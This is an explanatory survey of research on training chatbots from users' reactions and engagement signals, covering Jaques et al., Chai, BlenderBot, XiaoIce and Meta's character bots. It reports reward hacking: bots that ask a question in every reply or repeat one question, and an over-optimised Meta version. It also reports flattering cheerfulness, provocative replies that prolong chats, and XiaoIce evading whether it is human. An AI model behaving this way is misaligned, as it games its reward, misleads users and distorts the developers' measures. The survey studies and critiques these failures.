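Developers have to recruit, instruct and pay people to compare replies, but users react to a chatbot for free, with thanks, laughter, complaints or a change of subject. In 2019, researchers used such reactions as rewards for open-ended chat. Earlier work had mostly relied on rewards written by hand or on scores and ratings that people gave on request. Chatbots at the time were small and often barely coherent, but their rewards were simple enough that we can see how each one affected the chatbot's behavior.

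### Hand-written rewards and ready-made replies

In 2016, chatbots learned to converse by predicting the next line of film subtitles. They often fell back on "I don't know", and two copies talking to each other could exchange "See you later" indefinitely. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to cure this by letting two copies converse and rewarding each line for three properties:

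r = 0.25 · (ease of answering) + 0.25 · (new information) + 0.5 · (coherence)

A line counted as easy to answer if the original model was unlikely to follow it with one of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". It counted as adding information if it differed from the same speaker's previous line, and as coherent if it was easy to predict from the preceding lines and they were easy to predict from it.

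Training lengthened simulated conversations from 3.40 turns to 4.48. This measure favoured the trained model because the reward penalised dull replies and repetition, and either one ended a conversation. The human judgements are better evidence. Judges preferred the trained model's conversations by 72 per cent to 12, but its single replies by only 40 per cent to 36.

The trained model also tended to end its lines with a question. When asked its age, it answered "I'm 16, why are you asking?" Two copies of the model sometimes kept asking for each other's name and age. The repetition penalty didn't prevent this because it compared each line only with the same speaker's previous line. Li and colleagues concluded that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that matters in a conversation, and that rewards should ideally come from people.

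A team in Montreal soon had such rewards, through an Amazon competition to build a chatbot for its Alexa speakers. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning to choose replies, not to write them. Twenty-two separate programs each proposed a reply, and a learned policy selected one. One version of the policy learned from more than 5,000 recorded conversations that users had scored from 1 to 5, with the final score used as the reward for every reply. Another was trained in simulated conversations, with a prediction of how appropriate crowdworkers would find each reply as its reward.

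In the first live test, the policy trained on users' scores had the longest conversations, at 37.5 messages, but its average score of 2.86 only matched that of a simple hand-written rule. The policy trained in simulation scored 3.15 with 30.3 messages. Serban and colleagues suspected that some conversations ran longer because frustrated users repeated themselves, hoping for a better answer.

Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018) report in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* that the ranking of the two policies reversed in a second test and that the two scored almost the same in a third. In the first test, conversations of fewer than ten messages had higher average scores than those of 10 to 19 under all six policies. Each average was based on only 30 to 70 ratings, but some users who left early were evidently content.

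### Reading approval in the user's words

Natasha Jaques and colleagues, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to train chatbots on users' preferences without asking users for scores. They described their method, Way Off-Policy learning, in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) and *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020).

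The researchers trained over 40 chatbots on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, and put them on a website where people could talk to them about anything. The 2019 paper used 14,232 exchanges from this site. By 2020 there were 46,061, and 45,179 remained after the researchers removed profanity, one-character messages and invalid input. They then computed rewards from the text of these exchanges.

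| Cue | How they computed it | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | A model predicted which of 64 emojis suited the user's message, and cheerful emojis raised the score | Both papers |
| Laughter | A count of strings such as "ha" in the user's message | Both papers |
| Words typed | The number of words in the user's message | 2019 mix |
| Conversation length | The number of turns, shared out among the replies | 2019 mix |
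| Similarity | Closeness in meaning between the user's message and the reply; in 2020 also shared words | Both papers |
| Questions | 0.5 for a question word in the reply, and 0.5 for a question mark | Both papers |
| The chatbot's own sentiment and lack of repetition | The emoji model, and a count of repeated words | 2020 mix |

In the conversation about the silent friend, if the chatbot writes "You deserve better friends than that" and the user answers "haha thank you, you're so sweet", the sentiment and laughter rewards are both high. A reply that makes the user realise they cancelled the last three meetings may get only "I suppose so". On the question cue, "What happened?" earns a full point. "Did something happen between you?" earns half a point because it has no question word from the list. "Write to her when you feel ready" also earns half a point because it contains "when".

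The length cue gave utterance n in a conversation of N utterances a reward of γ^(N−n) · N, where γ is a number below 1 that shrinks the reward for utterances further from the end. If γ was 0.5 here, as in the rest of the training, the ninth utterance of ten received 5 points and the first received about 0.02, so most of the credit for a long conversation went to whatever the chatbot wrote just before the user left.

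For the 2020 paper, Jaques and colleagues computed 30 candidate cues and compared them with the up and down votes users could give each reply. The user's sentiment and laughter matched the votes, as did similarity and the chatbot's own sentiment and lack of repetition. Conversation length and specific vocabulary were no higher for replies that users had voted up. The evidence on questions is less clear. The researchers gave questions a tenth of the reward's total weight but left them out of an appendix list of cues related to votes.

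### Why untried replies look valuable

The researchers trained their models offline, on a fixed record of past conversations, so they could inspect a chatbot before anyone talked to it. This was a sensible precaution, because in 2016 users had taught a Microsoft chatbot offensive language within a day. However, learning from a fixed record has its own problem.

The method they started from, Q-learning, estimates the value of each possible next step. Here a step is one word from a vocabulary of 20,000. The value of writing word a after conversation s is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best word that could follow:

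Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it uses the highest estimate among the possible next words. Suppose all 20,000 possible next words are worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then be about 4. Q-learning uses this 4 to update the value of the previous word, so the error spreads backwards.

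A chatbot that learned while talking to people would use the overrated word, get a poor reaction and lower its estimate. When it learns from a fixed record of past conversations, nobody reacts to that word, so the estimate stays high. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) demonstrated the problem with a simulated hopping robot. Two copies of the same algorithm learned from identical data, but only one controlled the robot that generated the data. The other did much worse in every trial.

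Way Off-Policy learning has two defences. The first makes the estimates pessimistic. Dropout is a technique that switches off a random part of a neural network, so repeated runs give slightly different answers, which vary more where the network has seen little data. The researchers ran the network M = 5 times with different random masks d₁ to d₅ and kept the lowest estimate:

Q(s′, a′) = min over i = 1…M of Q(s′, a′; dᵢ)

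Suppose a familiar word has an average estimate of 1.0 with a spread of 0.1, and an untried word has an average of 2.0 with a spread of 1.5. A plain maximum picks the untried word. The lowest of five runs averages about 0.88 for the familiar word and 0.26 for the untried one, so using the lowest run favors the familiar word.

The other defence is the KL penalty. If q is the trained policy's distribution over whole sequences of words τ, and p is the base model's, training maximises

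E_q[ r(τ) ] / c − KL( q ‖ p )

with c = 2. This is the objective from the first section with β set to 2. For each word, it adds log p(a|s) − log π(a|s) to the reward divided by c. The first term penalises words that the base model finds unlikely. A word that the base model would write once in a million times loses 13.8 points, and would need 27.6 points of reward to make up for it. The second term discourages the policy from putting all its probability on a few words.

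### The chatbot that only asked questions

Without the KL penalty, the model learned to earn reward easily by asking a question in every reply and always using the maximum length of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). When greeted with "hey, what's up?", it replied "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting" and continued in a similar way until it reached the limit.

Its reward was a mix of cues, in which questions had a weight of only 10 to 16 per cent. But the chatbot can produce a question mark by itself, whereas laughter depends on the user. The reward also kept increasing when the chatbot asked questions in more than two-thirds of its messages, the rate that See and colleagues' raters had found most engaging. Neither mix rewarded long replies, so the extra length may have come from overestimating how much reward each further word would bring.

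With the KL penalty, the chatbot wrote recognisable English. It replied to the same greeting with best wishes and "i hope you have a great day", and the user thanked it for being sweet. It then said it was excited to meet new people. The user's thanks would count as positive sentiment, although the chatbot had neither answered the greeting nor shown any interest in the user.

The penalty fixed the models' language, but they could still earn rewards with polite, empty sentences, since the base model might write many of these and users reacted to them warmly. Jaques and colleagues noticed that all their models trained on users' reactions had become more cheerful and supportive, and measured this by counting phrases such as "you're right" and "that's a good idea". The change was especially strong in the model trained to make users laugh. This resembles the sycophancy of later chatbots, but the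 researchers did not check whether the users were right or their ideas were good.

### More approval and lower ratings

In the 2020 evaluation, 80 crowdworkers talked to the chatbots for at least six turns each and gave 600 sets of ratings. They rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, so total scores range from 5 to 35. The last column below shows how strongly each chatbot drew out the cues of approval that depend on users, in standard deviations from the average. Ψ-learning is a variant of Q-learning with a smoother maximum.

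| Chatbot | Quality | Diversity | Total | Users' cues of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.65 | 4.05 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning alone | 1.30 | 1.15 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with the dropout minimum | 1.53 | 1.60 | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| Method adapted from Fujimoto and colleagues | 1.80 | 3.22 | 10.17 | −0.20 |
| KL penalty with Q-learning | 2.23 | 2.65 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty with Ψ-learning | 1.98 | 2.30 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

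The KL penalty clearly improved offline learning, while the dropout minimum made little difference on its own. No trained chatbot, however, matched the base model it started from. The version with Ψ-learning got the most approval from users, but raters scored it almost five points below the base model. Training had raised the reward but lowered the quality of the conversation. The researchers found the same pattern with a stronger base model, which scored 18.59 against 14.67 for the best trained version.

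For the chatbots trained with the KL penalty, the largest drop was in diversity. This is surprising, since 30 per cent of the reward was for avoiding repetition. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the set of recorded conversations was too small, so the models settled on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. If so, more data would have reduced repetition, but not the reward's bias towards friendly reactions.

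The researchers also trained eight chatbots on one reward each. Of the eight, rewarding positive sentiment in users gave the best quality rating (2.60) and rewarding the avoidance of repetition gave the best total (15.48), but neither beat the base model. Rewarding similarity in meaning (12.85) or the chatbot's own cheerfulness (12.05) gave the lowest totals. Yet users' reactions showed more approval of the cheerful chatbot than of any of the other seven.

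Jaques and colleagues concluded that reactions in the text are a better training signal than votes, partly because users rarely voted. Their ratings don't establish this, since the chatbot trained on votes scored 2.53 for quality and the one trained on users' sentiment scored 2.60, each with a margin of error of about half a point. The case for reactions therefore rests on how plentiful they are. The researchers acknowledged that their rewards had not raised human ratings of quality, and they left open what to optimise.

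### Rewarding the whole reply

These failures may have occurred because the training worked on single words. Whether a reply repeats an earlier one or asks a sensible question depends on the whole reply. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2020), Saleh, Jaques and colleagues used a base model that wrote in two steps. It first drew a list of numbers that represented the coming reply, then chose the words. Their method, VHRL, adjusted both steps, whereas the usual method adjusted only the choice of words. The chatbots practised on copies of themselves, with rewards for positive sentiment, questions, similarity, low repetition and low toxicity.

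The question reward gave the clearest result. The chatbot trained only at the word level learned to repeat a single question. Of the ten chatbots compared, it had the longest conversations, at 12.98, and the lowest total rating, 9.80 out of 28. VHRL with the same reward had the highest rating, 14.14, with a conversation length of 11.68. It also earned less of the question reward than the word-level chatbot, so some of its advantage may have come from optimizing a poor reward less successfully.

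Across the ten chatbots, the correlation between conversation length and total rating is −0.56, but it is −0.08 without the one that exploited its reward by repeating its question. Length therefore did not indicate quality among the other nine, and it was misleading for the excluded chatbot.

Saleh and colleagues then combined all five rewards, expecting a mixed reward to be harder to exploit. VHRL scored 14.49, the untrained base model 14.27 and word-level training 13.84. VHRL's lead of 0.22 points over the base model is too small to show that it improved conversation, but unlike the earlier offline method, it did not make conversation noticeably worse. Training against toxicity also cut swearing by more than two-thirds, from 1.5 per cent of the base model's replies to test messages. It is easier to design a reward that targets a fault a program can recognise than one that targets good conversation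 in general.

### Cues from users of modern chatbots

*Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation* (2023) still used similar cues, scoring replies by their length, similarity, question marks and expressions of surprise such as "Wow".

Language models can extract far more from a user's reply than a count of "ha" can, but rewards based on the reply may still favour the wrong behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that promoting responses that drew praise and suppressing those that drew complaints can make a model worse. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, many of the messages that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's safety rules, and the users were praising it for complying. GPT-4o-mini also found only about 36 per cent of the feedback that human annotators had marked in whole conversations, and about 39 per cent of what it labelled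 as feedback was not feedback.

A recent alternative does without a score for the user's mood. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who complains "I said YES or NO only" after a long answer. The method asks how likely the model would have been to write each token of its answer if it had already seen the complaint, and compares this with the original probability:

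log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

Here x is the conversation, o the user's follow-up and yᵢ the i-th token of the answer. The difference is negative for tokens that the complaint makes less likely, such as the start of an unwanted explanation, and training makes those tokens rarer. The model thus learns what was wrong with the answer, which it couldn't learn from a sentiment score. The method still depends on the user noticing the fault, and a user who enjoyed hearing that they deserve better friends has no reason to complain.

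## Rewards that predict longer conversations and return visits

A company can train or select a chatbot's replies based on how long users talk and whether they come back, which it can measure without interpreting what they write. Retention is often the figure a business most wants to raise.

### Turns per session at XiaoIce

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in 2014, and over 660 million people had subscribed by 2018. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) measured its success mainly by the average number of conversation turns per session, which was 23. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) gave an expected average of ten or more turns for a social chatbot, but only several for a customer-service system. The same long session might therefore count as a success for a companion chatbot and a failure for a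 customer-service system.

Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could inflate this number. A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation, while a skill that quickly books concert tickets shortens it. They therefore averaged the number over one to six months, reasoning that few people would return to a bland chatbot.

However, an average over sessions includes only the sessions that took place. Suppose 100 users have sessions of 10 turns and another 100 have sessions of 30, for an average of 20. If everyone in the first group stops using the chatbot, the average rises to 30. Zhou and colleagues also tracked the number of active users, which would show this loss.

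One of XiaoIce's sample conversations shows another weakness. When a user asked whether XiaoIce was human, it answered "you'll know it after chatting with me more", which invites another turn by withholding an honest answer.

### Chai's labels and reward model

Irvine and colleagues turned such counts into training labels. On the Chai app, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot's reply, and labelled the reply by what the user did next:

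- **Continuation:** the reply scores 1 if the user went on to send at least K more messages, and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, K is 1.
- **Retry:** the reply scores 0 if the user pressed the button that generates a new one, and 1 otherwise.
- **Both:** the reply scores 1 only if the user continued and did not ask for a new reply.

In the first section's example, the good advice that led the user to close the app and write to the silent friend would score 0 for continuation, 1 for retry and 0 for the combined label.

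Irvine and colleagues then trained GPT-2, a small language model, to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. In most tests, the chatbot was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The app used best-of-N sampling, sending the highest-scoring of four candidate replies, and the researchers never updated the chatbot's weights. Best-of-four sampling is much weaker optimisation than a long run of reinforcement learning.

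Most of the A/B tests lasted about twelve hours and measured only mean conversation length. With 12 million training examples, the continuation reward lengthened conversations by 50.9 per cent and the retry reward by 20.6 per cent. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the improvement, while a reward model ten times as large added 5.

Conversation length also depended on things other than the content of the replies. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6 per cent. Choosing each reply from 16 candidates instead of four made conversations 13.6 per cent longer, but the researchers kept to four because more candidates cost more and took longer to generate.

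### When length and retention disagree

For the main comparison, Irvine and colleagues assigned separate groups of new users to each reward model, and one group to the chatbot without a reward model, for thirty days. The table gives changes relative to the group without a reward model.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Retention at day 30 |
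|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| Not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These are relative changes. If 5 per cent of users would normally still be active on day 30, a 30.3 per cent increase would raise that to 6.5 per cent.

A company that judged these models by conversation length would choose the continuation reward, which raised retention the least. The retry reward barely lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much as the continuation reward did. This difference in retention is probably real, because it is about twice the combined margin of error. The combined reward's lead over the retry reward is less certain, because it is smaller than their combined margin of error.

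Chai's usual testing procedure could have missed this, because the researchers normally ran a thirty-day test only if a reward model had beaten the previous best on conversation length, which the retry reward would not have done. The effect on retention also kept growing through the month, roughly with the logarithm of the number of days, so a shorter test would have underestimated it.

It is unclear why the retry reward kept more users. Requests for new replies fell by similar amounts under all three rewards, so that reduction can't explain the difference. Perhaps the continuation label penalises replies that leave users satisfied and ready to stop. People also leave conversations for reasons unrelated to the last reply, such as going to bed, whereas a request for a new reply is a direct response to the last one.

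Irvine and colleagues also trained reward models on users' star ratings. Conversations grew 8.7 per cent longer with a model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars, and 9.8 per cent longer with one that predicted at least three. With a model that predicted the top rating of four stars, the increase was only 1.2 per cent, plus or minus 2.5. Users had given four stars to 84 per cent of the messages they rated, and the researchers concluded that avoiding poor replies mattered more than seeking the best-rated ones. But they reported only conversation length for these models, and the retry reward would also have looked weak in the thirty-day test if judged by length alone.

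The manuscript is unfinished. An "X" stands in for two missing numbers, the gain from setting K to 2 and the size of a training set. There is also a leftover note to add a sentence of explanation, and the same table appears twice. None of this affects the thirty-day figures, but the result still needs replication.

The researchers did not measure accuracy, safety or users' well-being, so the A/B tests cannot show whether the users who stayed longer were better or worse off for it. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023), published three months later, acknowledges that chatbots might harm well-being and describes measures for safe content, robustness and transparency.

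### Chai's later tests

In a blog post about the reward model, Chai Research calls retention its "north star metric" and conversation length an approximation. A retention test takes a month, during which users may be exposed to a bad model. According to the post, no single signal marks an engaging reply, so the company looked for signs of bad ones. Users regenerated about 20 per cent of the more than 70 million replies its models wrote each day, edited 3 per cent and rated 1 per cent.

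Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, told the technology podcast Latent Space that waiting thirty days was "insanely slow" and that the company had cut the wait to about three hours. A three-hour test can't observe whether someone returns a month later, so its usefulness depends on how well early behaviour predicts later return. The comparison above shows how conversation length can fail to predict it.

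In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) returned to thirty-day tests. They combined three chatbots of 6 to 13 billion parameters, choosing one at random to write each reply. Each chatbot used the reward model from the earlier work to select its replies. The combination had higher retention and engagement than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, and Lu and colleagues described its conversations as higher in quality. Because the tests measured use, that conclusion again assumes that more use means higher quality.

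They acknowledged that retention "may not perfectly align" with what matters, and added a measure of time spent. They described it as the average per visiting user, but their formula divides by everyone assigned to the group, so a user who has left counts as zero. The formula is arguably the better measure, because a chatbot can't improve its score by losing its least interested users.

Retention and time spent again gave different results. Vicuna, one of the three component chatbots, had the lowest initial retention the paper reports, but then lost users more slowly than any other chatbot tested. Its time spent hardly differed from the baseline's.

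The conflict also appears among individual users. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, found that the 10% of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, while the 10% with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average. The study can't show that long sessions drove people away, because some users may have come with one large problem and others for a daily greeting.

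### What kind of reply keeps people talking

Irvine and colleagues did not report how the replies their reward model selected differed from those it rejected. Pang, Roller and colleagues examined this question with Meta's BlenderBot in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023). They trained a separate classifier for each of several signals, using 3.1 million of BlenderBot's replies to members of the public and the users' responses. One classifier predicted whether the user would reply at all, which is Chai's simplest continuation label. Others predicted whether the user's reply would have at least a certain number of words, or whether it would express positive feeling.

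BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies to each of 200 conversations, and each classifier selected the one it scored highest. As at Chai, the chatbot's weights stayed the same. Crowdworkers judged whether the selected replies or BlenderBot's ordinary ones were more sensible, engaging and friendly. GPT-3.5 labelled the replies for controversy, unfriendliness and other properties, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90 per cent of the time.

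In the table, a selection method's lead is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| Signal the classifier predicts | Lead over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
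| User writes at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| Positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Selecting messages likely to get any reply produced the most controversial messages, and crowdworkers saw no improvement in quality. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial messages provoke users into answering. Selecting messages likely to get a joyful reply halved the rate of controversial messages and improved the chatbot's messages overall.

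With 200 replies per method, some of these differences could be chance. The "user replies" signal produced 49 controversial messages (24.5 per cent), compared with 34 among the ordinary replies and 17 under the joy signal. If the samples are treated as independent, the gap between 49 and 17 is more than four times its standard error, but the gap between 49 and 34 is less than twice its standard error. The evidence that rewarding continuation produces more controversy than rewarding joy is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes an ordinary chatbot worse.

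Not every signal related to length lowered the crowdworkers' ratings. Selecting for user replies of at least 20 words gave the largest lead of all, although it also produced more unfriendly messages. Someone may write 20 words because the chatbot asked a good question, or because it annoyed them. When the researchers set aside chatbot responses that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, this method's lead grew from 12 points to about 16. A signal of user effort may therefore be useful if a separate check removes responses that get that effort by provoking the user.

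The joy signal also has drawbacks. Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy could prevent serious conversations about injustice or everyday misfortune. Replies under the joy signal were more pleasant but no more sincere, with 22.5 per cent insincere compared with 20 per cent of ordinary replies.

These results concern only the next message. Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages a user would send, but they abandoned that signal because their classifier was right only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The length of a conversation is evidently hard to predict from one reply, so in practice a reward for continuation mostly rewards getting one more message from the user.

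### How use can rise while benefit falls

Provoking the user is only one way to prolong a conversation without serving them. Kleinberg and colleagues' model, introduced in the first section, covers more cases. In it, p, which the researchers call the content's moreishness, is the probability that the user continues to the next item on impulse. The variable q is the probability that the user, on reflection, still wants more, and v is the average value of a wanted item.

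The first section considered a change that only makes a product more compulsive, but most changes to a chatbot have mixed effects. Making it warmer and funnier may make each message more enjoyable and also make the chatbot harder to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues represent this by letting value, v, rise with moreishness, p. In the following example, v is 1.5 + p, q is 0.8, and the user's time is worth 1 per item elsewhere.

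| Moreishness (p) | Value per item (v) | Session length | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 5.0 | 2.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 5.3 | 3.42 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 6.0 | 4.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 8.0 | 3.25 |
| 0.85 | 2.35 | 10.7 | 1.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises, the user at first gains more from better messages than they lose by staying too long. Their benefit peaks when p is about 0.55 and then declines, while sessions keep getting longer. Just before the user gives up, at p ≈ 0.87, sessions last almost twelve items and the user gains nothing. A company that tested each change by session length would approve every step up to that point, and the method would look sound because the early changes do help the user.

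Use and benefit can also diverge when users don't act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises use differs from the content that maximises benefit, the content that maximises use must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer with less value per item. They illustrate the second case with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

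Suppose p is 0, and a chatbot gives clear advice worth 2 per message over five messages on average. The user's net benefit is 5. If the chatbot spreads the advice over ten messages worth 1.4 each, the net benefit falls to 4, but the conversation is twice as long. The user willingly reads every message because each is still worth more than the time it takes. XiaoIce's ticket-booking skill, by contrast, serves the user better with fewer turns.

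Kleinberg and colleagues also work out when maximising use is safe. If no available content has moreishness above a, and every item's average value is within b of a typical value v₀, then the benefit lost by maximising use is at most

2b · T + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

where T is the session length under the content that would benefit the user most. For a = b = 0.1, v₀ = 2 and T = 5, the loss is at most about 1.2, compared with a benefit of around 5. Maximising use is therefore reasonable when nothing on offer is very hard to leave and all of it is about equally worthwhile. Open-domain chat does not obviously meet the second condition, since one conversation may be idle banter and the next may concern a divorce.

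A company can't observe p or v directly, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing session length with the number of people who visit. People differ in what else they could do with their time. Suppose another user in the example has time worth 1.45 per item. This user visits when p is 0.5 but stays away when it is 0.75, even though the first user's sessions are still getting longer. Average session length among visitors therefore rises as some people leave. Longer sessions with fewer visitors suggest that the content is like junk food, which people keep consuming after they stop wanting it.

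In Chai's experiment, the continuation reward raised both conversation length and retention compared with a chatbot that had no reward model, which doesn't fit this pattern. Compared with the retry reward, it led to longer conversations but fewer returning users. This suggests that some of the extra length came from replies that made conversations hard to leave or took longer to satisfy users, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

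Kleinberg and colleagues also note that moreishness does not capture every feature of addiction, because past use doesn't change future preferences in their model. A companion chatbot might raise retention by making users dependent on it, and under the model those visits would wrongly count as evidence of benefit.

A company could get some of the missing information by surveying a small sample of users after their conversations. In the model, satisfaction eventually rises with session length if interest usually outlasts impulse (q greater than p), and eventually falls if impulse usually outlasts interest. The company could use the survey to find out which case applies, then decide how far to trust its much larger set of usage data. It would still have to ask users again later about advice whose results take weeks to appear.

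### Engagement as the goal of Meta's character chatbots

The most detailed recent account comes from Meta, where users can create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, developed with the stated aim of increasing engagement. It reports breadth, the average share of periods in the test window in which a user was active, and depth, the total engagement of users who were active at all. Reporting both helps because depth could rise just because less interested users left.

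Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch in July 2024 improved both breadth and depth in week-long A/B tests. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5 per cent and depth by 18.2 per cent over its predecessor, while version 14 raised breadth more, by 8.8 per cent, and depth less, by 11.2 per cent. Letting the chatbot send images unprompted contributed to an earlier gain in breadth, so greater engagement did not always come from better replies. Week-long tests are too short to reveal effects on retention that build up over a month, as they did at Chai.

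Unlike Chai's researchers, Nie and colleagues updated the chatbot's weights. Their main reward came from trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. They also trained a model to predict whether the user would continue within ten minutes, but did not use it in reinforcement learning because they found that such signals were prone to reward hacking. Romantic role-play and image requests, for example, had different ratios of positive to negative labels, so a reward model could predict the labels well by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the reply. The signals also reflected users' mood earlier in the conversation.

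Researchers at Meta predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, and used that prediction as an additional score when choosing replies for the next round of fine-tuning. The score still shaped the chatbot, but the chatbot could not search for new replies that exploited it. Han and colleagues, also at Meta, approached retention indirectly by training on heart reactions, which were associated with users still being active in their second week.

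Version 12 was optimised too far against the main reward. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on conversations from the app, but in only 43.7 per cent on conversations from internal testers. In the live test, breadth was almost unchanged and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60 per cent and treat anything above 65 as a warning. This protects against a reward that fails to predict engagement, but not against engagement that rises for reasons that don't benefit the user, which would count as a success in the live test.

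Nie and colleagues tracked more than engagement. Violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6 per cent in version 2 to 5.8 per cent in version 8, and unnecessary refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20 per cent to under 5 per cent. New versions also had to pass automated safety tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies.

General ability declined. Version 7 scored 50.5 per cent on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0 per cent for the Llama model that Meta used for comparison. On a broad test of knowledge, it scored 79.5 per cent and the Llama model scored 83.6. Fine-tuning for casual chat might have caused such losses even without a reward for engagement, and being worse at mathematics may not make a chatbot a worse companion.

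The change in tone is more relevant to conversation. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 per cent. Nie and colleagues consider this an improvement because the chatbots became more supportive without becoming preachy. But flattery would also raise this figure, and they don't report testing whether the chatbots agree with users who are wrong.

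## Rewards that predict users' reactions to a message

It is hard to tell from the length of a session which message the user valued. A heart or a thumb is a deliberate reaction to one message. Han and colleagues used hearts to train versions of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, and then tested them on the public.

### Why Meta chose hearts

They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and associated with long-term satisfaction. To check the association, they compared new users' first-day reactions with retention, counting users as retained if they were active 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for how many messages each user sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

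Hearts had the strongest positive association with users staying. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds.

This is a weak basis for expecting a reward for hearts to improve retention. Users leave hearts on only about 0.1 per cent of messages, so ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate. The most successful chatbot in the study raised the rate from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the fitted relationship would imply that this increase raised their odds of staying by only about 0.02 per cent. More likely, people who enjoy the chatbot both leave hearts and come back. Han and colleagues did not report retention for the chatbots they trained on hearts.

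### Predicting hearts

The training set contained a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. At the natural rate, only about a thousand would have had hearts, so the researchers raised the share to 10 per cent. They then trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to estimate p, the probability that a reply would receive a heart, by minimising

loss = −s · log p − (1 − s) · log(1 − p)

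where s is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 if not.

The zeros are a problem, because most people who like a reply don't react to it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a visible reaction as the joint result of liking a reply and bothering to react. For hearts, this gives

P(heart) = P(user likes the reply) · P(user leaves a heart, if they like it)

Suppose 90 per cent of users like a clear answer about a tax form, but only one in 2,000 of those who like it leaves a heart. Suppose also that 60 per cent like a warm goodbye, and one in 200 of those who like it leaves a heart. The goodbye then earns hearts almost seven times as often, and a perfect predictor of hearts would score it higher, even though fewer people liked it.

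Another concern is that users react to isolated replies and so never compare two answers to the same message. To test whether this matters, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, discarded one reply from each pair, and trained a reward model on the remaining replies as separate good and bad examples. The model was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the full pairs. However, a rater had judged every reply, so the test doesn't show what happens when most of the users who are satisfied give no feedback.

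Given one reply with a heart and one without, the classifier scored the reply with the heart higher 85 per cent of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's live tests of those versions.

A company can use such a predictor to screen new versions before users see them. But Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to raise this score, so the correlation could not show what would happen if it did. The classifier was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues recommend screening with it only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

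### Mixing hearts with helpfulness and safety

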